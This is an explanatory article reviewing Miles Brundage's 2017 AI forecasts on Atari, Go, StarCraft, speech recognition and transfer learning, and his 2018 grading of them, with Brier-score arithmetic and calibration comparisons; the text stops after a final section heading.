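# Miles Brundage's AI forecasts for 2017 and how he graded them

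## What did Brundage forecast in January 2017, and on what basis?

Miles Brundage published thirteen AI forecasts for 2017 on his personal website on 4 January that year and graded them publicly a year later. Each had a stated probability, and nearly all had a deadline. Most concern games: Atari video games, Go, StarCraft and a set of three-dimensional mazes. The others concern speech recognition, transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task to learn another) and whether human-level AI would arrive in 2017.

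Brundage was then working on AI policy at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks to humanity. His biography in Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018) also lists him as a doctoral candidate at Arizona State University. He wanted to record forecasts that could be proved wrong within a year, so that he could learn how far to trust his own judgement. In a 2017 openDemocracy interview, *Gains from AI could mean humans live for leisure some day*, he said that if we can't forecast reliably over a year, we will probably have even more trouble over longer periods.

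Brundage had written about forecasting AI progress before he made the 2017 list. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), he complained that people who argued about automation or runaway machine intelligence rarely explained their theories of AI progress in enough detail for anyone to test them. Most existing predictions asked when "human-level AI" would come. He thought this question was too narrow, because machines already far outperformed people at some tasks and AI could matter economically well before it reached that level. He drew several lessons from earlier research on forecasting. Short-term technology forecasts generally do better than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones. In AI, predictions from an explicit model generally beat intuition. A simple exponential curve fits the progress of many technologies surprisingly well. His Atari forecasts applied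 most of these lessons, but much of the rest of the 2017 list did not.

### The Atari benchmark

AI researchers used Atari games to test how general a learning method was. They took one untrained system and trained a separate copy of it on each of some 49 to 57 games, using deep reinforcement learning. In this technique, a neural network receives the screen images, chooses joystick moves, and adjusts itself by trial and error to earn more points. The learning method had to cope with every game without redesign, although each trained copy played only one.

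Researchers measure the length of training in frames, the individual game images. In 2016 they commonly used 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second.

Raw points mean different things in different games, so researchers rescale them:

human-normalised score = 100% × (system's score − random score) ÷ (human's score − random score)

Random play therefore gets 0%, and a professional game tester working for the AI company DeepMind gets 100%. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the tester earns 1,200, a system that earns 2,700 points scores 250%.

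The last step is to reduce dozens of percentages to one figure, and the choice between median and mean matters a lot. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) compared three learning methods on the full set of games. Its new method, PGQL, had a mean of 877.2% and a median of only 145.6%. Q-learning, an older method, had a mean of 756.3% and a median of 58.9%. A3C, a DeepMind method from earlier in 2016 in which many copies of the player learn in parallel, had a mean of 636.8% and a median of 107.3%. So Q-learning beat A3C on the mean but scored far lower on the median, where it fell below the human tester.

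A few games allow enormous scores. A machine that never tires can collect dozens of times the tester's points in one of them, and that single result raises the mean but barely changes the median. Brundage therefore considered the median arguably more meaningful, but he forecast both.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) explained that he had meant the forecasts below to refer to the best result from a single system with a single set of hyperparameters across games. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning speed, that a researcher fixes before training. He had not stated this rule in the 2017 post.

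### Extending the lines

On 23 April 2016, Brundage tweeted a graph of the best published mean and median Atari scores over time. Through each series he drew a linear trend line, which adds the same amount every year, and an exponential one, which multiplies by the same factor every year. He acknowledged in the tweet that a serious version would include error bars.

On 19 May he forecast that, if progress was fairly predictable, the best median score would be roughly 190 to 250% by the end of the year. The forecast was for the "no-op" condition, in which the system idles for a short, random time before it begins to play. He based the range on the two lines in the median graph, assuming that the trend was either linear or exponential and that the next scores would land between them. It was a casual forecast, which he labelled a "sidenote".

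By January 2017 Brundage had two new data points, both from papers DeepMind had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. He placed them roughly at the bottom and the top of his range and concluded that the forecast had been about right. He found this interesting because people often claimed that progress in general AI was nonexistent or impossible to predict.

That verdict looks generous. Brundage did not name the two papers beside the median graph, but the top of the range matches the 250% median of UNREAL. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, which adds side tasks to A3C, such as learning to change what appears on the screen and predicting the next reward. The lower point was probably PGQL, which he named beside the graph of means. PGQL's median of 145.6% is more than 40 points below the bottom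 of the range.

The two scores also came from different procedures. O'Donoghue and colleagues used the same settings on all games, though they kept the best of five runs for each. Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 random settings on every game and reported the average of the best three. Under the single-setting rule that Brundage later stated, UNREAL doesn't count, and the best median of 2016 was about 150%, short of his forecast. His 2015 paper gives a reason for this strict reading. In it he argued that, other things being equal, a result represents more progress the less human tuning it needs, and he praised an earlier DeepMind system for playing many Atari games without per-game adjustment.

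So the track record behind the new forecast was weaker than he thought. In January he reasoned that only the higher of the two points really mattered, since he was forecasting the highest reported score, and that median scores might therefore be growing exponentially. He extended the lines another year and forecast, with 80% confidence, a median score between 300 and 500% at the end of 2017. That range allowed for both linear progress and "a certain speed of exponential progress". He had 60% confidence in the upper half of the range, 400 to 500%.

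How bold the forecast was depends on which score it is compared with. Its lower bound was a fifth higher than UNREAL's 250% and about double PGQL's 145.6%.

Brundage had made no forecast for the mean in 2016, but the graph showed that he would have been too cautious, because PGQL's mean, which he gave as 877.23%, was above even his exponential line. He drew a steeper curve and forecast, with 60% confidence, a mean between 1,500% and 4,000%, or 1.7 to 4.6 times PGQL's mean, within a year. He admitted that the range was wide because he did not know the exponent.

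Brundage again acknowledged in the post that none of these forecasts had error bars. He pointed to a published method by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, which calculates error bars from the number of data points and how much a technology's rate of progress has varied, but he did not apply it. His ranges therefore reflect uncertainty about the shape of the curve, and the 80% and 60% figures are his own judgement of how much to trust a line drawn by eye. He also noted that scores must eventually reach a ceiling, because each test game lasts a fixed time, and that he had not tried to work out where it was. He set no limit on the computing power or the number of frames a winning system could use, although his 2015 paper had urged forecasters to state such inputs.

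### The old tweets

Before making new forecasts, Brundage reviewed his old ones. He described the review in a 3 January 2017 supplement to his main post. He downloaded all his tweets, searched them for words such as "forecast", "predict", "extrapolat*" and "expect", and found many more predictions than he remembered. He reproduced most of them with a comment on how each had turned out, and left out those he found extremely vague or uninteresting.

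The most clearly specified of Brundage's earlier forecasts was about Go. On 12 March 2016, midway through the match in Seoul between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, he tweeted that he had predicted an AlphaGo victory with 65% confidence. He had also given a 90% chance that the winner, whichever side it was, would win 4–1 or 5–0. He had made the original prediction in a Facebook comment on 1 March, before the first game. AlphaGo won 4–1. Brundage claimed little credit, since many people had expected AlphaGo to win and he had not been extremely confident.

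In June 2013 he had bet on three teams to do well in the opening round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military competition. One of them, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, came first out of 28. He discounted this success too, because he had been an intern there and had seen how hard the team was working.

A forecast he tweeted in January 2015 fared worse. He guessed that DeepMind would move steadily on to newer and harder video games, and that in 2016 it would be dominating many hard games from around 2000. Instead, DeepMind was still publishing results on old Atari games and building its own new test environments. He called the forecast misguided and vague.

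Brundage's earlier forecasts, made on Twitter, were often hard to grade because they were vague. In December 2015, for example, he tweeted that 2016 would make the broad usefulness of speech recognition clear, but he later found no way to measure whether it had. Most of the old tweets also lacked probabilities, so he could not compute a Brier score, the standard measure of accuracy for probabilistic forecasts, without making up probabilities afterward. For 2017, he collected his forecasts in one place and gave each a confidence level.

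### The thirteen forecasts

Brundage said he had thought a lot about some of the forecasts but "just came up with" others "in a few minutes" for the post.

Two more forecasts concerned *Montezuma's Revenge* and Labyrinth, both of which DeepMind used in its research. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so a system that learns by trial and error gets almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind's threshold for "human-level" play was 75% of the tester's score, and Brundage noted that some systems were already close to it. Labyrinth is a collection of first-person 3D levels with mazes to explore, fruit to gather and opponents to tag. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that UNREAL had reached a mean of 87% and a median of 92% over 13 levels. Brundage said he lowered his confidence because he knew Labyrinth less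 well than Atari.

Brundage's forecast about learning efficiency is less well supported than it seems. He started from the claim that UNREAL learned about ten times faster than A3C, meaning it needed about a tenth of the data, and predicted a further doubling. But Jaderberg and colleagues reported the tenfold figure for Labyrinth, and Brundage was forecasting results on Atari. The graph he showed in support tracked points per day of computing time, not points per frame. He did say he had not looked very closely at the data.

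Brundage cited early results from researchers at Alberta who had applied deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, to StarCraft, a game in which players command armies in real time. He expected the technique to reach the top of the annual contest between StarCraft programs. He was less sure that a program would beat a professional human player, and included that prediction partly because it was more interesting than some of the others.

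The table labels a forecast "trend" if Brundage extended published measurements, "experts" if he relied mainly on what specialists told him, and "impression" if he went by his general sense of the field. He later said he had based the speech and *Montezuma's Revenge* forecasts on the views of a few optimistic experts, and the transfer-learning forecast on the "hotness" of the subject. The other labels are inferences from the reasons in his post.

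| Forecast | Threshold | Deadline | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Atari score | Best median between 300 and 500% | End of 2017 | 80% | Trend |
| Median Atari score, narrower range | Best median between 400 and 500% | End of 2017 | 60% | Trend |
| Mean Atari score | Best mean between 1,500 and 4,000% | End of 2017 | 60% | Trend |
| No human-level AI | No broadly human-level system; no leader of a major lab claims one; known gaps in common sense and fluent all-purpose language remain | End of 2017 | 95% | Impression |
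| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Score over 120% of the human level | End of 2017 | 70% | Experts |
| Labyrinth | Mean and median both at a superhuman level, set at 120%, on DeepMind's usual tasks | End of 2017 (implied) | 60% | Impression, from one system's scores |
| Impressive transfer learning | A "really impressive" result; any one of these suffices: a *Science* or *Nature* paper, a keynote at the ICML or ICLR conference, widespread tech coverage, or agreement of 7 in 10 independently chosen experts | During 2017 | 70% | Impression |
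| Source of the transfer-learning result | Progressive neural networks or elastic weight consolidation, two 2016 techniques for learning new tasks without losing old ones, help to achieve it | During 2017 | 60% | Impression |
| Speech recognition | Better than human results on most recognised benchmarks, say 7 of 10 that experts suggest | End of 2017 | 60% | Experts |
| AlphaGo unbeaten | No human wins a five-game match against a version very similar to the Seoul one on similar hardware | None ("ever") | 90% | Impression |
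| Deep learning in StarCraft | One of the top three programs in the annual competition uses it in some way | 2017 competition (implied) | 60% | Impression, from early results |
| StarCraft professional beaten | An AI system beats a professional player; match format left open | End of 2018 | 50% | Impression |
| Atari learning efficiency | A system reaches A3C's score with 5% of A3C's data | End of 2017 | 70% | Trend, loosely read |

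Only four of the thirteen forecasts rest on trend data. Two of those four are about the median score, and they overlap, so a median between 400 and 500% would make both come true. Together they imply a 60% chance of a median in that range, a 20% chance of one between 300 and 400%, and a 20% chance of one below 300% or above 500%. Brundage thus considered 400 to 500% three times as likely as 300 to 400%, which is a strong bet on exponential growth given that he had just written that such growth "might" be under way.

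Brundage did not say whether his 60% forecast about the source of the transfer-learning result assumed that an impressive result would occur. If it did, he put the chance of an impressive result involving one of the two techniques at .7 × .6, or 42%. If he meant a 60% chance outright, he was about 86% sure (.6 ÷ .7) that any such result would involve one of the two techniques, which hardly fits his use of the word "weakly" for this prediction.

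## How did each forecast turn out by the end of 2017?

Brundage published his verdicts on 4 January 2018, exactly a year after he made the forecasts. He counted seven as true and four as false. He set aside the one about the source of the transfer-learning result, and the deadline for the one about beating a StarCraft professional was still a year away.

Brundage had help with six of the eleven verdicts. Marc Bellemare, lead author of the 2013 paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, gave his opinion on the five Atari forecasts. Sebastian Ruder, a transfer-learning researcher, advised on the forecast about transfer learning.

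| Forecast | Result Brundage relied on | Judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Atari score, 300 to 500% | 434% | Brundage, Bellemare | True |
| Median Atari score, 400 to 500% | 434% | Brundage, Bellemare | True |
| Mean Atari score, 1,500 to 4,000% | Means above 1,500% in one paper | Brundage, Bellemare | True |
| No human-level AI | None appeared | Brundage | True |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* above 120% | No reliable score that high | Brundage, Bellemare | False |
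| Labyrinth above 120% | Mean 165%, median 133.5% | Brundage | True |
| Impressive transfer learning | No single result stood out | Brundage, Ruder | False |
| Source of the transfer-learning result | None | Brundage | Not counted |
| Speech recognition | Noise, accents and overlapping speakers still caused errors | Brundage | False |
| AlphaGo unbeaten | 3–0 win over Ke Jie | Brundage | True |
| Deep learning in StarCraft's top three | Best such program came fourth | Brundage | False |
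| StarCraft professional beaten | No such match yet | None | Open until the end of 2018 |
| A3C's Atari score with 5% of its data | One system's learning curve | Brundage, Bellemare | True |

### Atari scores

Both median forecasts came true because of one DeepMind system, Ape-X. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes how it ran 360 copies of the player at once on each game, each trying random moves at a different rate. The copies sent their experience to a shared memory, and a single learner trained mostly on the moments where its predictions were furthest off. Ape-X reached a median of 434% over 57 games using the same settings on every game, which satisfies Brundage's single-setting rule. Brundage took the figure from a version on OpenReview, a site where researchers post papers for review.

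The 434% is a no-op score. Horgan and colleagues also tested Ape-X from "human starts", where the system takes over at a random point in a game that an expert has begun. This is harder because the system can't rely on situations it knows from its own play. The median was 358%, which is within the 300 to 500% range but below the narrower one. Brundage did not name a starting condition in January 2017, but his 2016 forecast from the same graph specified no-op starts, so 434% is the natural figure to use.

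The single-setting rule matters because without it, UNREAL, a system from 2016, would have passed 300%. Its makers tuned it game by game, and Brundage had put its score at about 250%. Horgan and colleagues list 250% as its score from human starts and 331% as its score from no-op starts.

Ape-X trained on 22.8 billion frames per game, or about 12 years of continuous play, using 376 processor cores and a graphics processor (GPU). The best result with resources like those of 2016 was a median of 223%, from Rainbow, another DeepMind system. Rainbow combined six published improvements to DQN, DeepMind's original deep-learning Atari player (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017, *Rainbow*), and trained on 200 million frames per game with one GPU. Brundage thought that longer training or a few additions might have taken it past 300%.

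On comparable hardware, the median rose much more slowly than Brundage had forecast. He put the best single-setting score of 2016 at about 150%, while Horgan and colleagues list one method from that year, Prioritized Dueling, at 172%. Rainbow therefore beat the best 2016 score by between 50 and 75 points, but needed a gain of about 130 to 150 to reach the bottom of Brundage's range.

For the mean, Brundage cited NoisyNet. In *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017) added random noise to a network's internal weights so that the player would explore more varied strategies, and let training adjust the amount of noise. They applied this to three existing methods. One of them, Dueling, had a mean of 1,908% with the noise and 2,102% without it. Both scores are well inside Brundage's range, but the higher one came from a method that other researchers had published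 in 2016, and the new technique lowered it.

Two games account for about 1,600 of the 1,908 percentage points in the 57-game average. In *Atlantis*, the noisy system scored about 8.8 million points against the human's 29,028, a human-normalised score of roughly 53,000%. In *Video Pinball*, it reached about 38,000%. The average over the other 55 games is about 320%.

Other systems' scores show that the mean is a poor measure of general ability. Ape-X's median was almost three times the noisy system's, yet *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) lists its *Atlantis* score as 944,498, about a ninth of the noisy system's. Rainbow's mean was 874%, according to the scores collected in *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). PGQL had reached almost the same mean, 877%, in 2016, although Rainbow's median was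 much higher.

### Bellemare's objection

Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results available. But he told Brundage that such systems use far more computing power than their predecessors, so comparing the two is "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than measuring progress in the technology. He believed that, with computing power held equal, the forecasts about Atari scores had all failed. He added that most of the measures had improved significantly, and that there was a case for making such methods work on large distributed systems.

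Brundage replied that the forecasts were true as originally stated, with no condition about computing power. He accepted that readers of the verdicts without this caveat might think AI had progressed more than it had.

This is the right way to grade the forecasts, because adding a limit afterwards would have changed them. Earlier Atari scores had not come from equal hardware either. Horgan and colleagues list Gorila, a 2015 DeepMind system, as using more than 100 processors per game.

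Bellemare's point about progress also holds, at least for the median. When Horgan and colleagues raised the number of players from 8 to 256 on six games, performance kept improving even though the learner made no more updates than before, so part of the 434% median came from scale. The difference in resources was much smaller for the mean. Brundage said the high scores took 300 million frames per game, compared with a typical 100 or 200 million. The mean's dependence on two games is a bigger problem.

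### Learning efficiency

The efficiency forecast was the hardest to grade. To work out 5% of A3C's data, Brundage needed to know how many frames A3C had used, but Bellemare could not find the number in the A3C paper.

Both men looked at the same graph, which shows Rainbow's median score rising over 200 million frames alongside the curves of older methods. Brundage judged by eye that Rainbow had passed A3C's final score by 10 million frames, or 5% of the total.

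That reading is doubtful. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) estimates Rainbow's median at about 70% at the 10-million mark, though it is unclear whether that means frames or moves. When Fortunato and colleagues ran A3C themselves, its median was 93%. Hessel and colleagues state only that Rainbow passed every older method in the graph, including A3C, within 44 million frames.

Bellemare first assumed that A3C had used about 320 million frames, 5% of which is 16 million. From the graph, he thought Rainbow had needed about 7 to 8% of A3C's data, or 22 to 26 million frames, so the forecast had narrowly failed.

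He then estimated A3C's training length by finding where its learning curve in the UNREAL paper reached A3C's published mean score. This suggested about 1 billion frames. Five per cent of that is 50 million, about twice what Rainbow had needed, and Bellemare changed his answer to yes. If his reading of the graph is right, the forecast is true only if A3C trained for more than roughly half a billion frames.

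The higher estimate is more credible. Bellemare said it implied 180 frames per second, which sounded right to him for four days of training. This works if 180 is the speed of each processor core. Horgan and colleagues list A3C as training for four days on 16 cores, which would produce 995 million frames at 180 frames per second per core. At 139 frames per second, the speed of each Ape-X player, the total would be about 770 million, which is still enough. The forecast therefore probably came true, but for Bellemare's reason, not Brundage's.

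### Labyrinth, Go and human-level AI

The Labyrinth verdict depends on a calculation that Brundage made himself. The scores came from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), which describes a way to adjust a system's settings while it learns. Forty copies of UNREAL trained in parallel, each with different settings. From time to time, a copy that was doing badly adopted the weights and settings of a better one, changed the settings slightly at random and continued training. The best copy averaged 106% of human performance over 15 levels, compared with 93% when the copies did not learn from one another.

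106% is below Brundage's threshold of 120%, but his forecast was about the tasks DeepMind had "historically used", and two of the 15 levels were not in the UNREAL paper. Brundage removed those two and calculated a mean of 165% and a median of 133.5% for the other 13.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the published average. If 106% were the mean of the same scores, the two levels Brundage removed would have to average about −280%, which is far worse than random play. He presumed that 106% was a median. That is possible if both removed levels were among the weaker ones, but Jaderberg and colleagues describe the figure as performance averaged across all levels. Nobody else checked the calculation, so this forecast is less clearly correct than those about Atari medians. Brundage was also more lenient about tuning here than with Atari, because Population Based Training adapts the settings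 as it learns each level.

For Go, Brundage pointed to AlphaGo's 3–0 victory in 2017 over the Chinese champion Ke Jie. He considered the winning version "pretty similar" to the one that played in Seoul. By then DeepMind also had AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. In retrospect he thought the forecast looked too easy, though it had perhaps been less obvious after Lee Sedol won the fourth game in Seoul.

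However, Brundage had written "ever" in the AlphaGo forecast, so a single lost match in 2017 would have disproved it, but no number of wins could confirm it. The match against Ke Jie also had three games, not five. Brundage left open the forecast about a StarCraft professional because its deadline had not passed, and by the same reasoning he should have left the AlphaGo forecast open, even though it looked safe.

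Brundage called his forecast that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017 a "freebie" and said he had resolved it by paying attention to the field.

### The four misses

*Montezuma's Revenge* was the clearest failure. The tester scored 4,753 points, so a system needed about 5,700 to reach 120% of that. The six systems that Fortunato and colleagues compared scored between 1 and 15.

After making the forecast, Brundage noticed one earlier training run that might have made it correct. The run, in a 2016 paper by Bellemare, scored well over 120%, but other runs with different random starting conditions or settings did not repeat the result. Brundage had not specified whether he meant a best run or an average, but he did not count it because researchers usually report some sort of average. He was right not to, because counting it would have made the forecast true before he made it.

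Brundage asked Ruder for his own judgement on the transfer learning forecast and for an estimate of what other experts would think. Ruder expected most of them to agree that the field had made significant progress, but he thought they would struggle to agree on one particular achievement. He suggested counting the forecast as a failure, and Brundage did.

This was a less demanding test than the one Brundage had set. He consulted one main expert, whom he chose himself, instead of ten chosen by someone else. He also didn't say whether he looked for a qualifying *Science* or *Nature* paper, conference keynote or wave of press coverage. Ruder's answer makes a hit unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

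Brundage then set aside his forecast about the source of the result, which he now called "implicitly conditional" on an impressive result happening. Later research had cited both techniques he named, but in his view nothing earth-shattering had come of them.

Brundage departed furthest from his own test when he graded his speech recognition forecast. The test had been 7 of 10 benchmarks, and he had said that passing it would not mean perfect speech recognition. A year later he judged whether machines could recognise speech in general, without asking experts for a list of benchmarks or counting how many had been passed. He concluded that they could not, based on the fact that no leading laboratory had claimed they could and on a blog post he linked to by the speech researcher Awni Hannun. Background noise, accents and several people talking at once still caused problems.

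Brundage also mentioned that researchers had claimed superhuman results on some additional benchmarks in 2017, but he did not say how many, so it is impossible to tell how close the count came to seven. He suspected that a bigger investment in data might have been enough. The largest collections he knew of were still about the size of those from 2016, at around 20,000 hours of transcribed speech. He thought it might take a few hundred thousand hours to find out, so "unproven" would have been a fairer verdict than "false". He also admitted that he did not know much about the subject.

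Brundage's StarCraft forecast missed by one place. He checked the slides reporting the results of the annual tournament between StarCraft programs, and they mentioned deep learning for the fourth-place program but not for any of the top three.

Brundage could have graded this forecast more leniently, since he had titled it "StarCraft progress via deep learning" and researchers had made some progress on parts of the game. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues used Population Based Training to raise A3C's average on six small tasks in *StarCraft II*, the game's sequel, from 36% to 39% of human performance. Brundage said he was disappointed with his wording, which didn't make clear whether a top-three finish was necessary. To avoid favouring himself, he decided that it was.

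Brundage graded his StarCraft and speech forecasts inconsistently. Each had a broad title and a specific test in the text. He graded StarCraft by the test and speech by the title, "Speech recognition essentially solved", and both choices counted against him.

The forecast that an AI system would beat a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 had become a bet. No such victory was publicly known by January 2018. Brundage was not surprised, since he had given it only a 50% chance and the forecast had another year to run.

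## How good was a score of .22, and is the arithmetic right?

Brundage's score of .22 is slightly better than the .25 he would have got by giving every forecast a 50% chance. His sum contains one term too many, and without it the score is .21.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

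Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which means the forecaster was completely certain and wrong every time.

Brundage gave the wider median Atari forecast 80% and it came true, which adds (.8 − 1)² = .04 to the sum. He gave the *Montezuma's Revenge* forecast 70% and it failed, which adds (.7 − 0)² = .49. One miss at 70% therefore adds about as much to the sum as twelve hits at 80%.

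The squaring also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of .7 × .09 + .3 × .49 = .21. If they say 90% or 50% instead, their expected score worsens to .25.

A forecaster who says 50% every time will score .25 without knowing anything about the questions. Brundage wrote that .25 means "you're essentially forecasting randomly", which is not quite right. Someone who picks probabilities at random will average .33, as the forecasting platform Metaculus points out in an analysis of its own AI questions.

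### The extra term

Brundage published the expression he typed into the online calculator Wolfram Alpha, so anyone can check it. The table groups the expression's terms by confidence level and verdict.

| Confidence and verdict | Squared gap | Terms in his sum | Forecasts he said he counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, true | .0025 | 1 | 1 |
| 90%, true | .01 | 1 | 1 |
| 80%, true | .04 | 1 | 1 |
| 70%, true | .09 | 1 | 1 |
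| 60%, true | .16 | 3 | 3 |
| 60%, false | .36 | 3 | 2 |
| 70%, false | .49 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 11 |

The twelve terms add up to 2.6825. Dividing by 12 gives .2235, which he rounded to .22.

The sum includes three terms of .36, the score for a miss at 60%, but only two of the forecasts Brundage counted, on speech recognition and the StarCraft tournament, were misses at 60%. The third .36 is for the forecast about the source of the transfer-learning result. Brundage had said he would not count that forecast, but he included its score in the sum, right after the term for the main transfer-learning forecast.

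Without it, the 11 terms sum to 2.3225 and average .211. This average is a recalculation from Brundage's figures, not a score he gave himself. In November 2026 his post still showed .22, with no correction.

The error made his forecasts look slightly less accurate than they were. The twelve-term sum would be right if he had meant the 60% as an unconditional probability, because the forecast would then count as a miss, but he did not grade it that way.

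### How much the verdicts matter

Reversing one verdict changes the eleven-term score by .018 if the forecast had 60% confidence, .036 at 70% and .055 at 80%. Several of Brundage's verdicts were close calls, so the range of possible scores is wide.

| Change to the grading | Score |
|---|---|
| None (eleven forecasts) | .211 |
| Three Atari score forecasts false | .302 |
| Atari efficiency forecast false | .248 |
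| Labyrinth forecast false | .229 |
| StarCraft tournament forecast true | .193 |
| Speech forecast left out as unproven | .196 |
| "No human-level AI" left out | .232 |
| "No human-level AI" and AlphaGo both left out | .257 |

Brundage's score changes most if the three forecasts about Atari scores are counted as failures, which Bellemare thinks they were if computing power is held equal. Brundage would then have done clearly worse than someone who said 50% every time. However, his forecasts did not require equal computing power.

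The two median forecasts are also not independent. Ape-X made both true, so Brundage got credit twice for one result. If Ape-X had appeared a few months later, both would have failed and his score would have been .284. A delay to that one paper would have pushed him past .25, which he thought would take a few changed forecasts.

The last row of the table, the least flattering to Brundage, leaves out the two forecasts that he himself came to see as too easy. The other nine average .257, so his whole advantage over .25 comes from those two.

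### Was he overconfident?

A Brier score alone does not show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which introduces a test for AI forecasting systems, notes that a forecaster can score well by telling likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident. Checking calibration requires comparing the stated probabilities with how often the forecasts came true.

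Brundage's average confidence over the eleven forecasts was 70%, and seven of them (64%) came true. The next table breaks this down. Its last column gives the score a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect at the same confidence levels, which is p × (1 − p) for each forecast.

| Confidence | Came true | Expected to come true | Brier score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | .240 | .240 |
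| 70% | 1 of 3 | 2.1 | .357 | .210 |
| 80 to 95% | 3 of 3 | 2.65 | .018 | .099 |
| All | 7 of 11 | 7.75 | .211 | .193 |

Exactly 60% of the forecasts Brundage made with 60% confidence came true. They still scored .24, which is the best expected Brier score for events that really have a 60% chance, and is barely better than the .25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. Almost half of his forecasts were at this confidence level, which is a large part of why his overall score was so near .25.

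Two of the three forecasts at 70% failed, those on *Montezuma's Revenge* and transfer learning, and they account for 42% of the corrected sum. But three forecasts are a small sample. Even if each really had a 70% chance, one or none of them would come true about 22% of the time.

The same problem affects the whole list. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with Brundage's confidence levels would score .193 on average. If the forecasts were independent, luck alone would give that score a standard deviation of about .05, and allowing for the overlap between the two median forecasts raises this only to .052. Brundage's .211 is well within one standard deviation of that average.

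His score fits mild overconfidence just as well. If every forecast was 10 percentage points less likely to come true than he said, the expected score would be .234, and his .211 is about halfway between that and .193. The gap between .193 and .234 would reach two standard deviations only with around 65 forecasts like these.

Even that may be optimistic for comparing one person with another. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants, whose typical errors in judging probabilities ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. Tournaments of 100 questions did not reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy, because luck in how the events turned out outweighed them. Eleven forecasts can rule out little more than gross incompetence.

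### What to compare it with

Brundage thought the score gave an incomplete picture. Nobody had measured how predictable AI progress was, so he couldn't tell whether .22 was poor or respectable for the subject. He also noted that forecasters choose their own questions, and that he could have improved his score by adding many near-certain forecasts. Ten more as safe as "no human-level AI", all correct, would have lowered the corrected score to .112. Nobody else had answered his questions either, so his score couldn't be compared with other people's, as it could be in a forecasting tournament.

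The closest comparison from the same period is a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey asked how many years it would take until various tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Patrick Levermore (2023) took the median answers for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code, and checked which ones AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He counted ten, while the experts had expected about nine, and calculated a Brier score of .21 for their forecasts.

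Levermore originally published a score of .19, then raised it after readers' comments led him to change two verdicts, on StarCraft and on whether AI could explain its own play in a game. Changing those two verdicts out of 32 moved his score about as much as changing one disputed verdict moves Brundage's.

The match between the experts' .21 and Brundage's corrected .21 means very little. The survey covered more than five years and asked what would be feasible, not what would happen. Levermore also rounded the probabilities down. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he scored the forecast as 10%, although the right figure for the date he used was between the two. He acknowledged that this was unfair to the experts.

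The two sets also differed in how hard they were to score well on. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains, someone who knows only the share of events that will happen, b, and gives it as the probability every time can expect a score of b × (1 − b). No forecaster knows b in advance, but ten of Levermore's 32 tasks came true, so this strategy would have scored .215, practically the same as the experts. For Brundage's eleven forecasts it would have scored .231. He did a little better than that, though again the two easy forecasts account for the difference.

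Metaculus offers a larger sample. Its users' combined forecasts scored .207 over 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, and the platform objected to a claim that this was "near chance". It simulated the outcomes many times, assuming the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than .207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. By the same reasoning, a score of .21 doesn't show that Brundage forecast badly. But with 64 questions, Metaculus had much better grounds than he did for claiming to do better than someone who always answered 50%.

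Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a more recent test of calibration, a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Only three of its yes-or-no questions could be settled. They were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier score was .258. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

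The numerical questions are more useful. Respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, much as Brundage put 80% on a median Atari score between 300 and 500%. The result fell within 87.0% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but only 57.7% of those for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Over all seven numerical questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. But the ranges cover only seven outcomes, and a single surprise, such as the jump in revenue, can make a large share of respondents wrong at once.

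## What did Brundage learn, and have later events borne it out?

Brundage drew five lessons from the review. Whenever he was wrong, he had overestimated progress. He had trusted a few optimistic experts too much. His forecasts were more accurate in fields he knew, and when he relied on trend lines rather than impressions of which fields were "hot". Vague wording and poor reporting in AI papers had also made the forecasts hard to grade.

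The lessons about experts and vague wording hold up best. The others are plausible, but eleven results are too few to establish them. Three of Brundage's four misses came true within about a year of their deadlines, which suggests that he was often more wrong about timing than about what AI could do.

### Errors in one direction

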